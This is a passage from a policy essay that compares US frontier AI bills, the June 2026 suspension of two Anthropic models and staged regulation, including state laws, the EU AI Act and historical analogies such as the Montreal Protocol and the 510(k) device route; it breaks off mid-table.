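Congress has two main bills to consider. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan are the lead sponsors of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has also shown legislators its own draft, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The table bases its entry on whom the draft would cover on the policy framework behind it, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it.

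| | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Anyone who makes, owns or substantially modifies a system trained with more than 10^26 operations | Developers above 10^26 operations; outside verification only for those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Developers of very large models that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |
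| Duties around release | Take part in government testing | Publish a report on the model; larger developers must also register | Test the model and publish a report |
| Who can stop a model | Nobody, if the developer takes part | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Grounds for stopping it | None | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries |
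| Challenge | No special procedure | Hearing at the department, then a federal court | The judge decides at the start |

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill looks most like a licence. A developer could not release a covered system, even as open source, without taking part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and handing over code, training data or weights on request. The minimum fine is $1 million a day. But no test result bars release, so a developer could launch a model the day after receiving a terrible report. The bill also does not define "participate", so an official might hold up a release for months by insisting that the tests were unfinished. The developer could still sue under general administrative law, but the bill provides no faster appeal.

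The bill would at least make officials plan the next stage. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a proposal for permanent oversight, including licensing requirements, and then update it every year. But Congress could ignore the proposal, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a post on a specialist blog, calls the programme a de facto regulatory scheme, but overstates the likelihood of the next stage by saying the programme would be "certain to morph" into active regulation.

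The FRONTIER Act would license private inspectors instead of models. Each of the largest developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation, which would report at least every six months on whether the developer was keeping catastrophic risk acceptable. Risk would count as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. If the verifier found a weakness, it would recommend a remedy, and the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or would do. The bill sets no penalty for not fixing the weakness, though later regulations could require a remedy. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes private verification, welcomed the bill but asked for more tools to make companies fix such problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

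In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's training, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making new findings. Unless the developer raised a constitutional claim, no court could review the provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, so a company could lose its product for six weeks before a judge looked at the case.

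Much depends on the meaning of "imminent catastrophic risk", which the FRONTIER Act defines as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. As in the state laws, a catastrophic risk only has to be foreseeable and material. On a literal reading, the risk must already exist, but the disaster need not be close. A model on sale with a small but real chance of helping someone kill 50 people might qualify. A company's lawyers would reply that this reading makes "imminent" almost meaningless, and a court might agree.

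Anthropic's draft seems narrower. It would cover only dangers from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before the model could be stopped. CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. The text is private, so outsiders cannot tell how much evidence the judge would need.

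All three proposals were still at an early stage in the latest reports before December 2026. The Senate had not acted on the Hawley-Blumenthal bill since referring it to a committee in September 2025, according to a June 2026 entry on LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The FRONTIER Act was in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could be ready for a floor vote in December. On 5 November, Baker Botts described Anthropic's text as an early, private draft. Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

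### One uncertain model under two rules

Suppose a developer, Alder, has trained a model called Heron. In tests, Heron gives some useful help with making a dangerous virus, but the testers disagree about whether it would get a beginner past the hardest steps. They put the chance that Heron is dangerous at 20%. Nobody knows of a plot to use it.

If the law requires prior approval, Alder has to show that Heron is acceptably safe. Alder can't, because nobody can yet rule out that 20% chance. So officials either refuse permission or approve a version that won't answer questions about virology.

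If the law gives the government only a power to halt, Alder releases Heron and the government has to show that Heron is dangerous enough to stop. Officials have the same inconclusive tests and no sign of an attack, so Heron stays on sale.

Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, Alder could release Heron once it had taken part in the tests. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary impose a provisional order, which would allow up to 45 days for better tests. Whether a court upheld a final order would depend on how it read "imminent". Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would probably struggle to persuade a judge that a disaster was imminent when nobody was known to be planning one.

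Which rule is better depends on how harmful each mistake would be. Suppose that releasing a dangerous Heron would do 100 units of harm, while keeping a harmless Heron off the market would lose 10 units of benefit. The expected loss is then 0.2 × 100 = 20 from release and 0.8 × 10 = 8 from refusal, so refusal is better even though Heron is probably harmless.

If h is the harm from a dangerous model and c is the benefit lost by blocking a harmless one, refusal is better when the chance of danger is above c/(c + h). For Heron, that threshold is 10/110, or about 9%. A rule that let officials act only when a model was more likely than not to be dangerous would make sense if the two mistakes were equally harmful, but they rarely are when the risks are catastrophic.

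But the calculation applies only if nobody can limit the harm after release. Suppose monitoring would let officials stop a dangerous Heron in time to prevent 70% of the harm. The expected loss from release then falls to 0.2 × 30 = 6, below the 8 for refusal, so it is better to release Heron and monitor it. The break-even chance of danger rises to 10/40, or 25%.

Early detection is plausible for fraud, because thousands of small cases would show that something was wrong. It is much less plausible for a virus, because the first case might be the catastrophe. It would also achieve little if Alder had published Heron's weights. Prior approval is therefore easiest to justify for publishing weights and for abilities whose first misuse could be disastrous. For most other dangers, a power to halt may be enough if officials hear about problems quickly. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would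 push federal oversight into frontier AI* quotes Daniel Ho of Stanford, who argues that testing before release is important but insufficient, and wants lawmakers to add reports of harmful events afterwards. Even a good licensing scheme would need these reports, because some approved models will turn out to be dangerous.

The calculation also assumes that officials weigh both mistakes fairly. Newspapers report deaths caused by an approved product, but few people notice when a useful product never appears. Officials who worry about their careers may therefore refuse too often, so a licensing law should make them explain refusals as well as approvals.

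### Permission without a licensing law

In June 2026 the American government stopped two models without a licensing statute. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for frontier models. According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, the order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing or pre-clearance. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on one company.

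In a letter, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

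The most likely legal basis, according to Just Security, was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog notes that this letter imposed the licence requirement on the models themselves, and questions whether export law allows that. Tech Policy Press points out that export rules were designed for identifiable items that pass from one party to another, while customers anywhere can use an online model at any time. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

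The directive had the same effect as refusing a licence, but without the usual procedure. The government published neither the directive nor its reasons, and Anthropic had no agreed test to pass. The 2 June order had given officials 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, but Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) judged that this work was almost certainly unfinished.

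Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that developers now need the government's permission to release a frontier model. That overstates the legal position, since the directive didn't require other developers to ask first, and even Anthropic's other models stayed available. But any developer planning a release now knows that officials may stop it within hours for reasons they keep secret, so a cautious company will consult them beforehand. This gives officials much of a licensing authority's influence without requiring them to set standards or answer appeals.

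The episode may also have made a licensing law more attractive to companies, because a statute can limit officials as well as empower them. The FRONTIER Act, introduced six weeks after the letter, would make its emergency procedure the only way for anyone in government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft would also stop other agencies from suspending models. But the FRONTIER Act's clause covers only imminent catastrophic risks, so officials could argue that they were acting against something else, such as foreign espionage. The June letter was so vague that it is hard to tell whether the clause would have applied.

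### Would a licensing authority learn enough?

People who see licensing as a step towards a fuller regime often argue that it builds expertise. To decide on applications, officials have to hire people who understand models and review evidence that companies would otherwise keep to themselves.

American drug regulation moved from a weak licence to a stronger one only after a disaster. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The law then let a drug onto the market if the government failed to object in time. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better safety evidence, and each incomplete application restarted the time limit for objecting. She was still asking when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. The weak licence had put a competent official in a position to ask the right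 questions, and the scandal helped to persuade Congress to pass the 1962 law requiring approval.

The American AI proposals differ in who would gain this experience. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have Energy Department staff test models themselves, which would prepare them well for later licensing decisions. But the bill provides no new money, as Chemical Facility Security News notes, and the department would have to compete with AI companies for staff. The FRONTIER Act would leave most testing to private verifiers. Officials would still learn something by judging whether each verifier's methods were adequate and by ordering extra assessments to check its findings. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the wider package the act came from would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and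 Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI systems. Congress would still have had to vote to provide the money.

Officials learn least from a power they use only in emergencies. A department that goes to court over a model once every five years gets little practice, and the staff who prepared the first case may have left before the second.

### Protecting the established companies

Licensing can also protect large companies from competition. Suppose an application costs $20 million. That is 0.2% of the budget of a developer spending $10 billion, but 20% for a challenger spending $100 million. Delay may hurt the challenger even more, because it has no older product to sell while it waits.

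American aviation shows how severely licensing can restrict competition. For 40 years until 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board admitted no new major airlines. An applicant had to show that the public needed its service, and existing airlines could argue that their own flights were enough. Congress then removed this requirement for domestic airlines but kept safety certification, and new airlines such as People Express soon appeared. The main obstacle had been the requirement to show public need. An AI licence should therefore depend on whether a model is acceptably safe, and rivals should have no right to argue that the market doesn't need it.

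Safety licences still cost money, so it matters who has to pay. The FRONTIER Act requires outside verification only of the richest developers, which places the heaviest burden on incumbents. This leaves a gap in safety, because a company that spends $9 billion over three years can train a model as dangerous as one from a company that spends $10 billion. The act would also let officials raise its coverage thresholds but not lower them.

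The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets no minimum company size and covers anyone who "substantially modifies" a system above its compute threshold. A start-up that adapted a published frontier model for hospitals would have to take part in the programme, as the original developer did. Free government testing, and a shorter review when the original model has already passed, would make such a rule much less of a barrier.

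### Who depends on whom

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Economists call this regulatory capture. Even a regulator that begins with good intentions may come to see problems as companies do, because companies supply its information and may later employ its staff.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows that a product can pass safety licensing and still be unsafe. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the checking on its behalf, and approved the aircraft in 2017. Two of the planes later crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. In 2020 a House committee blamed Boeing but also found the agency's oversight grossly insufficient.

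Without the power to demand evidence, officials depend even more on companies for information, which is a reason to support licensing. But a licence also affects how much everyone else trusts a product, so a badly run licensing authority could leave people less cautious than they would be without one. Airlines and passengers trusted the 737 MAX partly because the government had approved it. A hospital might likewise check a licensed AI model less carefully than one that nobody had approved.

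The FRONTIER Act would create another form of dependence, since a developer would choose and hire its own verifier. A verifier that wants repeat business has a reason to be generous. Credit rating agencies had a similar incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that packaged mortgages into securities paid for the ratings. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its highest rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

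Some provisions of the FRONTIER Act would reduce this danger. Verifiers would have to send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for a more favourable version first. Congress's auditors would report every year on verifiers' independence and on barriers to entering their market. Officials would also have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved failed to keep risk at an acceptable level, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

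Revocation is a weak deterrent when failures are rare. If a careless verifier has a 1% chance each year of a visible failure, it has about a 90% chance (0.99^10) of lasting ten years without one. The bill also shields verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they committed wilful misconduct. Officials would therefore need to repeat some assessments themselves, using their power to order extra ones. Better still, they could assign a verifier to each developer, so that verifiers could no longer win business by being lenient.

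A licence also gives a few officials a great deal of power over companies they may dislike. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to loosen contract terms against their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, as the R Street Institute recounts. When the export letter arrived four months later without detailed reasons, outsiders could not tell whether the dispute had influenced it. This is a good argument against secret and unlimited discretion, but a weaker one against a licensing statute, because the government could already stop the models without one. Written reasons, deadlines and an independent appeal would have made it harder to hide a decision based on a grudge.

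### When a licence becomes the last step

Whether licensing leads to a fuller regime depends partly on who benefits from the first version. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would earn their living from private inspection, so they would have a reason to oppose a government laboratory that did the same work. Developers might join them, especially as the act would override much of state law on frontier AI. A legislator who later proposed prior approval would be challenging an established industry, and might be asked why the existing inspectors weren't good enough. The legislator would have a strong answer if those inspectors had produced years of reports about weaknesses that developers had left unrepaired.

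Anthropic's draft would be harder to turn into a system of routine approval because it relies on a judge. Courts are good at protecting a company from an unjustified order, but they are badly suited to deciding dozens of applications a year from companies whose products change every month. A later licensing system would therefore need a new institution.

The Hawley-Blumenthal programme would have the most obvious next stage, since its staff would already be testing models and would lack only a standard for refusing them. Congress could first require approval only to publish the weights of models that might help someone make a biological weapon. Officials would then have to defend a small number of refusals, in cases where a halt after publication would be useless. If they could do that competently, Congress could reasonably let them decide more kinds of cases.

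## Do temporary and staged rules lead to the next stage?

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has two mechanisms for moving to the next stage. Its testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and until then officials would have to keep sending Congress plans for permanent oversight. Other rules set dates for later duties or tie stricter safeguards to the capabilities a model turns out to have. All of these mechanisms have been tried, in AI policy or elsewhere, and none has a very encouraging record.

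### End dates

A sunset clause gives a law an end date, so its supporters need a majority to keep it, rather than its opponents needing one to repeal it. In the US Senate, supporters will usually need 60 votes out of 100.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026, would have written most of the duties in the three state laws into federal law and stopped states from specifically regulating how developers build AI models. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan says this override would end three years after enactment. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) defends this time limit as a way of "forcing Congress to remain engaged" as the technology and the case law change.

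The pressure on Congress would depend on whether other provisions expire on the same day as the override of state rules. According to the official summary, only the override ends, so companies would keep their federal duties but lose their protection from state ones. They would urgently want another bill, and safety advocates could ask for something in return. But Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the audit and transparency duties would lapse too. Advocates would then also have something to lose, which would weaken their bargaining position.

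Many critics thought three years was too long. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, told a Washington panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). He had also signed a letter in which 203 state lawmakers predicted that companies would use the override to challenge other state laws in court, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains why such challenges might succeed. A law about how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive, but a law that forced developers to train their chatbots differently would be much harder to classify.

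Congress has passed a three-year override before, in 1998, when it barred states from taxing internet access while the industry was young. It extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016, by which time customers were used to untaxed bills and internet companies had good reason to defend them. By contrast, the federal ban on assault weapons, which Congress passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, lapsed in 2004 because its supporters no longer had the votes to renew it. An end date forces a decision, but the result depends on which side is better organised when the date arrives.

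The proposed federal override of state AI laws changed twice before Congress voted on it. The FRONTIER Act, which took over the draft's safety provisions in July, would bar states from imposing new obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office mentions no end date for this ban. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that instead used "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). For example, if the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 15 days, New York's 72-hour deadline would stand. It is less clear whether a state law would survive if it had a shorter deadline but covered fewer kinds of incident.

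In under six months, a temporary override became open-ended and then partial. The bill may lose its Republican support over the last change. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not agreed to the new version. After November's elections, the Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, four short of 60.

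### Duties to review

World trade law has a much stricter review clause than any of the state AI laws. A World Trade Organization agreement normally requires governments to have scientific evidence for sanitary measures, the rules that protect people, animals and plants from pests, diseases and contaminated food. Article 5.7 lets them act provisionally when the evidence is insufficient, as long as they keep looking for more.

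The leading case concerned fruit. Japan wanted to keep out the codling moth, so it made exporters prove that their treatment killed the moth on each variety separately. Approval for one kind of apple did not cover the next kind. The United States complained that nobody had shown that the variety made any difference. In *Japan – Agricultural Products II* (1999), the organisation's Appellate Body held that a provisional measure has to meet four conditions:

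1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The government bases the measure on the pertinent information available.
3. The government seeks the additional information it needs for a more objective assessment of the risk.
4. The government reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

A measure that fails any one of these loses the protection of Article 5.7. Japan failed the third because the information it had collected did not address whether varieties needed separate tests. It failed the fourth because the missing information was fairly easy to get, yet Japan had still not properly reviewed the measure almost four years after the agreement took effect. Japan dropped the testing requirement at the end of 1999.

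California's yearly review of its definition of a frontier model has no such penalty. Under a rule like Article 5.7, the state would have to seek evidence on whether the threshold was in the right place, for instance by testing some models below it. Collecting developers' safety frameworks would not be enough, just as Japan's data on fruit were not enough. If the tests were cheap and quick, the state could not put them off for years.

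But Article 5.7 only creates pressure for looser rules, because the governments that complain are those whose exporters want weaker restrictions. A similar clause in AI law would let companies challenge a threshold that covered harmless models. People worried about dangerous models below the threshold would need a matching right, such as permission for residents or a public advocate to sue when the state fails to review the models its law doesn't cover.

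The clause also does not always produce a prompt decision. In 2003 the European Union declared its ban on five growth hormones in beef provisional, and the ban was still in force two decades later. A review also needs someone with the authority to judge it, but the Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments.

### Promises tied to a capability

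A rule can also move to its next stage when a model passes a test. Supporters like this because people don't have to argue now about burdens that may never be needed. A company that thinks a dangerous ability is 20 years away and a critic who expects it next year can both accept strict safeguards that start only when the ability appears.

Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, defined safety levels modelled on those for biological laboratories. If a model reached a level before the matching safeguards were ready, the company would pause training or hold back the model until they were. Part of the policy worked in May 2025, when Anthropic released its new model, Claude Opus 4, with the stricter security and filters of the next level because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical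 training to make weapons of mass destruction.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company had kept the promise when that meant adding safeguards to a product it could still sell, but it withdrew the part that might have left it without a new product to sell.

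The exception has some logic. If the safeguards take six months to build, a company with an eight-month lead can pause to build them and still be two months ahead. If its lead is only two months, the same pause delays the first such model in the world by only two months, and a rival then sells one for four months before the company does. If the rival is more careless, the pause may make things worse. But companies at the frontier are often close together, so a pledge that applies only to a company with a large lead will rarely apply to anyone.

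A law could remove this problem within one country by giving all developers the same trigger. The state laws take a weaker approach, requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a company can't quietly ignore its own trigger. But it can change the framework as long as it publishes the change. The federal draft, which Future of Privacy Forum describes as closely tracking the state laws on this, gives companies 30 days to do so. A company could therefore revise its policy as Anthropic did without breaking any of these rules.

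It also matters who decides that the trigger has been reached. Under a company's own policy, the company designs the tests and interprets the results, and it has a strong interest in the outcome. The FRONTIER Act would partly separate these roles for the richest developers. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, though the Secretary could still decide to do nothing.

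### Timetables

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024 with most of its later stages already written into the law. Bans on a few practices applied from February 2025, and duties on general-purpose models applied from August 2025. Duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were to follow in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

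The early stages took effect on time, but the high-risk duties were delayed because Europe's standards bodies missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for detailed technical standards. This left companies facing legal duties without the usual means of showing that they complied. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties as part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus. The final version entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have applied. It moved the first duties to 2 December 2027 and the rest to 2 August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

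The timetable still made some difference. The high-risk duties would have started even if officials had left them unfinished, so officials had to get a new law through the Parliament and the Council to delay them. Passing it meant accepting new bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material. The Commission had first suggested starting the duties when the standards were ready, and no later than the new dates. Lawmakers chose fixed dates, so at least slow work on standards can't by itself postpone the duties again.

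A postponed rule can also be replaced with a weaker one. Colorado passed a broad law on AI discrimination in 2024, to take effect in February 2026, and then delayed it to June. On 14 May, before the law took effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that xAI and the US Justice Department had sued over the original law, but that no court had ruled. The law's opponents therefore got much of what they wanted without winning a case.

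Illinois could run into the same problem as Europe in 2028. Its audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to Mondaq, but there are no agreed standards for frontier AI yet. At the December panel, Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade association, said that lawmakers first had to define what an AI audit would measure. He has an interest in slowing the audits down, but the question is fair. If it is still unanswered in late 2027, companies will have the same argument for delay that worked in Europe.

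### Did one state law lead to the next?

The actual order of events was messier than in the usual account, where California started with transparency in 2025, New York followed with faster reporting, and Illinois added independent audits in 2026. If that account were accurate, the three states would be a good example of a first step leading to further ones.

California's legislature had already passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to adopt safety plans, keep the ability to shut their models down and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice, and this second attempt produced SB 53. The audits in Illinois were therefore an idea that had already failed in California, and legislators did not need experience with SB 53 to think of them.

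New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed California's SB 53. That version would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed the act in December only after agreeing on changes that brought it much closer to SB 53, and the final version has no such prohibition. SB 53, which was milder and signed first, seems to have made the RAISE Act milder too. Hochul had a ready alternative in California's text, and companies had a good argument that two large states should not have different rules.

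The California, New York and Illinois laws influenced each other's wording. Mondaq calls California's act a model for the one in Illinois, and the Illinois act took its 72-hour deadline and disclosure statement from New York. In a letter quoted in Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*, more than 130 campaign groups described the state laws as "intentionally harmonized". The groups wanted to show that a national override was unnecessary, but the laws' shared definitions support their description.

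It is harder to show that the first law caused the next. All the legislatures were responding to faster AI development, public worry and inaction in Congress. NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) reports that Republicans in Utah, Pennsylvania and Texas cited that inaction as their reason for writing AI bills, mostly on other subjects such as chatbots and child safety. States introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a count by Schruers's association. With so much activity, several states might well have passed frontier laws even if California had done nothing.

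Learning from the results of earlier laws can't explain much either, because Illinois legislators had hardly any incident reports or enforcement cases to learn from when they voted in May 2026. SB 53 had been in force for five months, and New York's act had not yet taken effect.

The earlier laws may also have made the next one easier for companies to accept, because a company that has already written a safety framework for California can use it in Illinois. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, and on the day the state's House passed it unanimously, the company published a governance framework designed to fit all three laws. This is some evidence that the earlier rules weakened opposition, although OpenAI may also have wanted a common state standard that Congress could copy.

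Fiefia's bill in Utah used the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law, but that was not enough for it to pass. A House committee approved it without dissent. The White House then wrote to the Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate. Virginia's legislature considered licensing private verifiers but ordered a study instead. California, New York and Illinois all had Democratic governors and legislatures, which could more easily ignore Trump's objections. The most plausible explanation is that shared pressures put frontier AI on the agenda, party control helped decide which bills passed, and earlier laws mainly shaped the content of later ones.

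Those laws also shaped the federal draft, which would have made large developers hire licensed verifiers and report on risk every six months, twice as often as in Illinois. For three years, it would also have stopped states from adding stricter rules on model development. So the state laws may have both made a stronger federal law more likely and provoked an attempt to stop the states from going further.

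### What survived the 2023 executive order

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 also looked like the first of several stages. It required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and the results of their safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

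Executive orders don't require a vote, so Trump could revoke Biden's on his own. A state law takes longer to pass, but its opponents must win votes in both houses of the legislature to repeal it. If the aim is to build on a measure later, that is a strong reason to prefer a weak statute to a somewhat stronger executive order.

Two things from the Biden period lasted. The 10^26 threshold passed into SB 1047, then into the three state laws and the bills in Congress. The government's AI Safety Institute, set up days after the order, survived under Trump as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The 2026 draft would have given it a permanent legal basis and authorised more than six times its current budget of $15 million. This partly supports Belfield's prediction that early structures create demand for more. The institute found new supporters, but it could not protect the reporting duties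 it was meant to help with.

### Three older first steps

People who argue about first steps often cite the Montreal Protocol, the Partial Test Ban Treaty, and the 510(k) pathway for medical devices in the United States. They choose these cases because the outcomes are well known. The cases can show how one stage helps or blocks another, but they cannot give a success rate. Estimating one would require listing all the rules that supporters once called first steps, including the many forgotten ones, and counting how many led to a next stage.

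#### The Montreal Protocol

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. The first version required industrial countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996. They also added other chemicals, most recently in 2016. Countries have now stopped making almost all the substances the treaty originally covered.

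The treaty made its controls unusually easy to tighten. Members had to reassess them at least every four years, using reports from scientific and technical panels. A two-thirds majority could then set stricter limits on chemicals already listed, and the decision bound all members without another round of ratification. Adding new chemicals required a formal amendment. From 1990 a fund paid developing countries' extra costs, and limits on trade with non-members gave countries a reason to join.

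Some of the Montreal Protocol's success had causes outside the treaty. Scientists had reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and by 1988 they had much stronger evidence that CFCs caused it. DuPont, the largest producer, announced that year that it would stop making CFCs, and it expected to sell the substitutes. The same treaty might have stayed modest if the science had been less clear or the substitutes had cost ten times as much.

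#### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but they could still test underground. The preamble promised further negotiations to end all tests "for all time". A comprehensive treaty opened for signature in September 1996, 33 years later, but has not entered into force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

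The partial ban on nuclear testing removed much of the pressure for a complete one. The public had been frightened by radioactive fallout, which was turning up in milk and in children's teeth. Once the tests moved underground, both the fallout and the protests declined. To win over the military and the Senate, President Kennedy also promised a vigorous programme of underground tests and continued support for the weapons laboratories. The United States carried out roughly 700 more tests before it stopped in 1992.

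The treaty was not necessarily a mistake. The negotiators had failed to agree on a comprehensive ban because they could not settle how many inspections would be needed to tell underground tests from earthquakes. If the realistic alternative in 1963 was no treaty, the partial ban prevented a lot of fallout and may not have delayed anything. But if the protests would have forced a better agreement by 1970, the partial ban did a lot of harm by preventing it. Historians can't determine which would have happened.

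#### The 510(k) route

In 1976 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to require evidence that new high-risk medical devices were safe and effective before they were sold. Because thousands of devices were already on the market, section 510(k) of the law let a company sell a new device if it was "substantially equivalent" to one of them. This route was meant to be temporary for high-risk devices. The FDA would review the older types one by one and either require full approval or decide that the type was less risky than it had seemed.

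The FDA never caught up, even though Congress told it to hurry in 1990. In 2009, Congress's auditors found that companies were still using the quick route for some high-risk types of device. Companies could also compare a new device with one that had itself been cleared by comparison with an older one, so after a long chain of comparisons, a product might have little in common with anything sold in 1976. Some artificial hips with metal balls and metal sockets reached patients this way. One widely used model was recalled in 2010 after it failed too often, and the FDA didn't require full approval for the whole type until 2016, 40 years after the original law.

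The Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government on health, reviewed the route in 2011 at the FDA's request. It concluded that a comparison with an old product generally can't show that a new one is safe and effective, and recommended replacing the route. The FDA kept the route and made smaller changes. By then companies had planned products and budgets around it for 35 years, and most devices the FDA reviewed before sale went through it.

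### Why some sequences continue

Research on climate policy offers the best explanation of why some staged rules lead to the next stage and others don't. *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization* (Meckling, Sterner and Wagner, 2017) argues that governments have often reached strict climate policies by supporting clean industries first. Subsidies for wind and solar power created companies and workers who benefited from the change and could then support a carbon price against opposition from the companies that lost from it. Economists usually recommend starting with the carbon price because it is cheaper, but it imposes visible costs before anyone has a stake in defending it.

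Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2018), in *Sequencing to ratchet up climate policy stringency*, ask which barriers block stricter policy and whether the first stage lowers them. They group the barriers into costs, winners and losers, institutions, and the fear that others will free-ride. In Germany, for example, guaranteed prices for solar power helped create a mass market, panels became far cheaper, and later targets cost less to meet. An early policy can also raise barriers, by creating losers who organise against the next policy or by using up public money and patience. The table applies the four groups to the older cases.

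| Barrier | Montreal Protocol | Partial Test Ban Treaty | 510(k) route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Fell as companies developed substitutes | Stopping all tests still meant giving up new weapon designs | Full approval stayed much more expensive than clearance |
| Winners and losers | Large producers could sell the substitutes | Weapons laboratories had a protected programme to defend | Manufacturers depended on the quick route |
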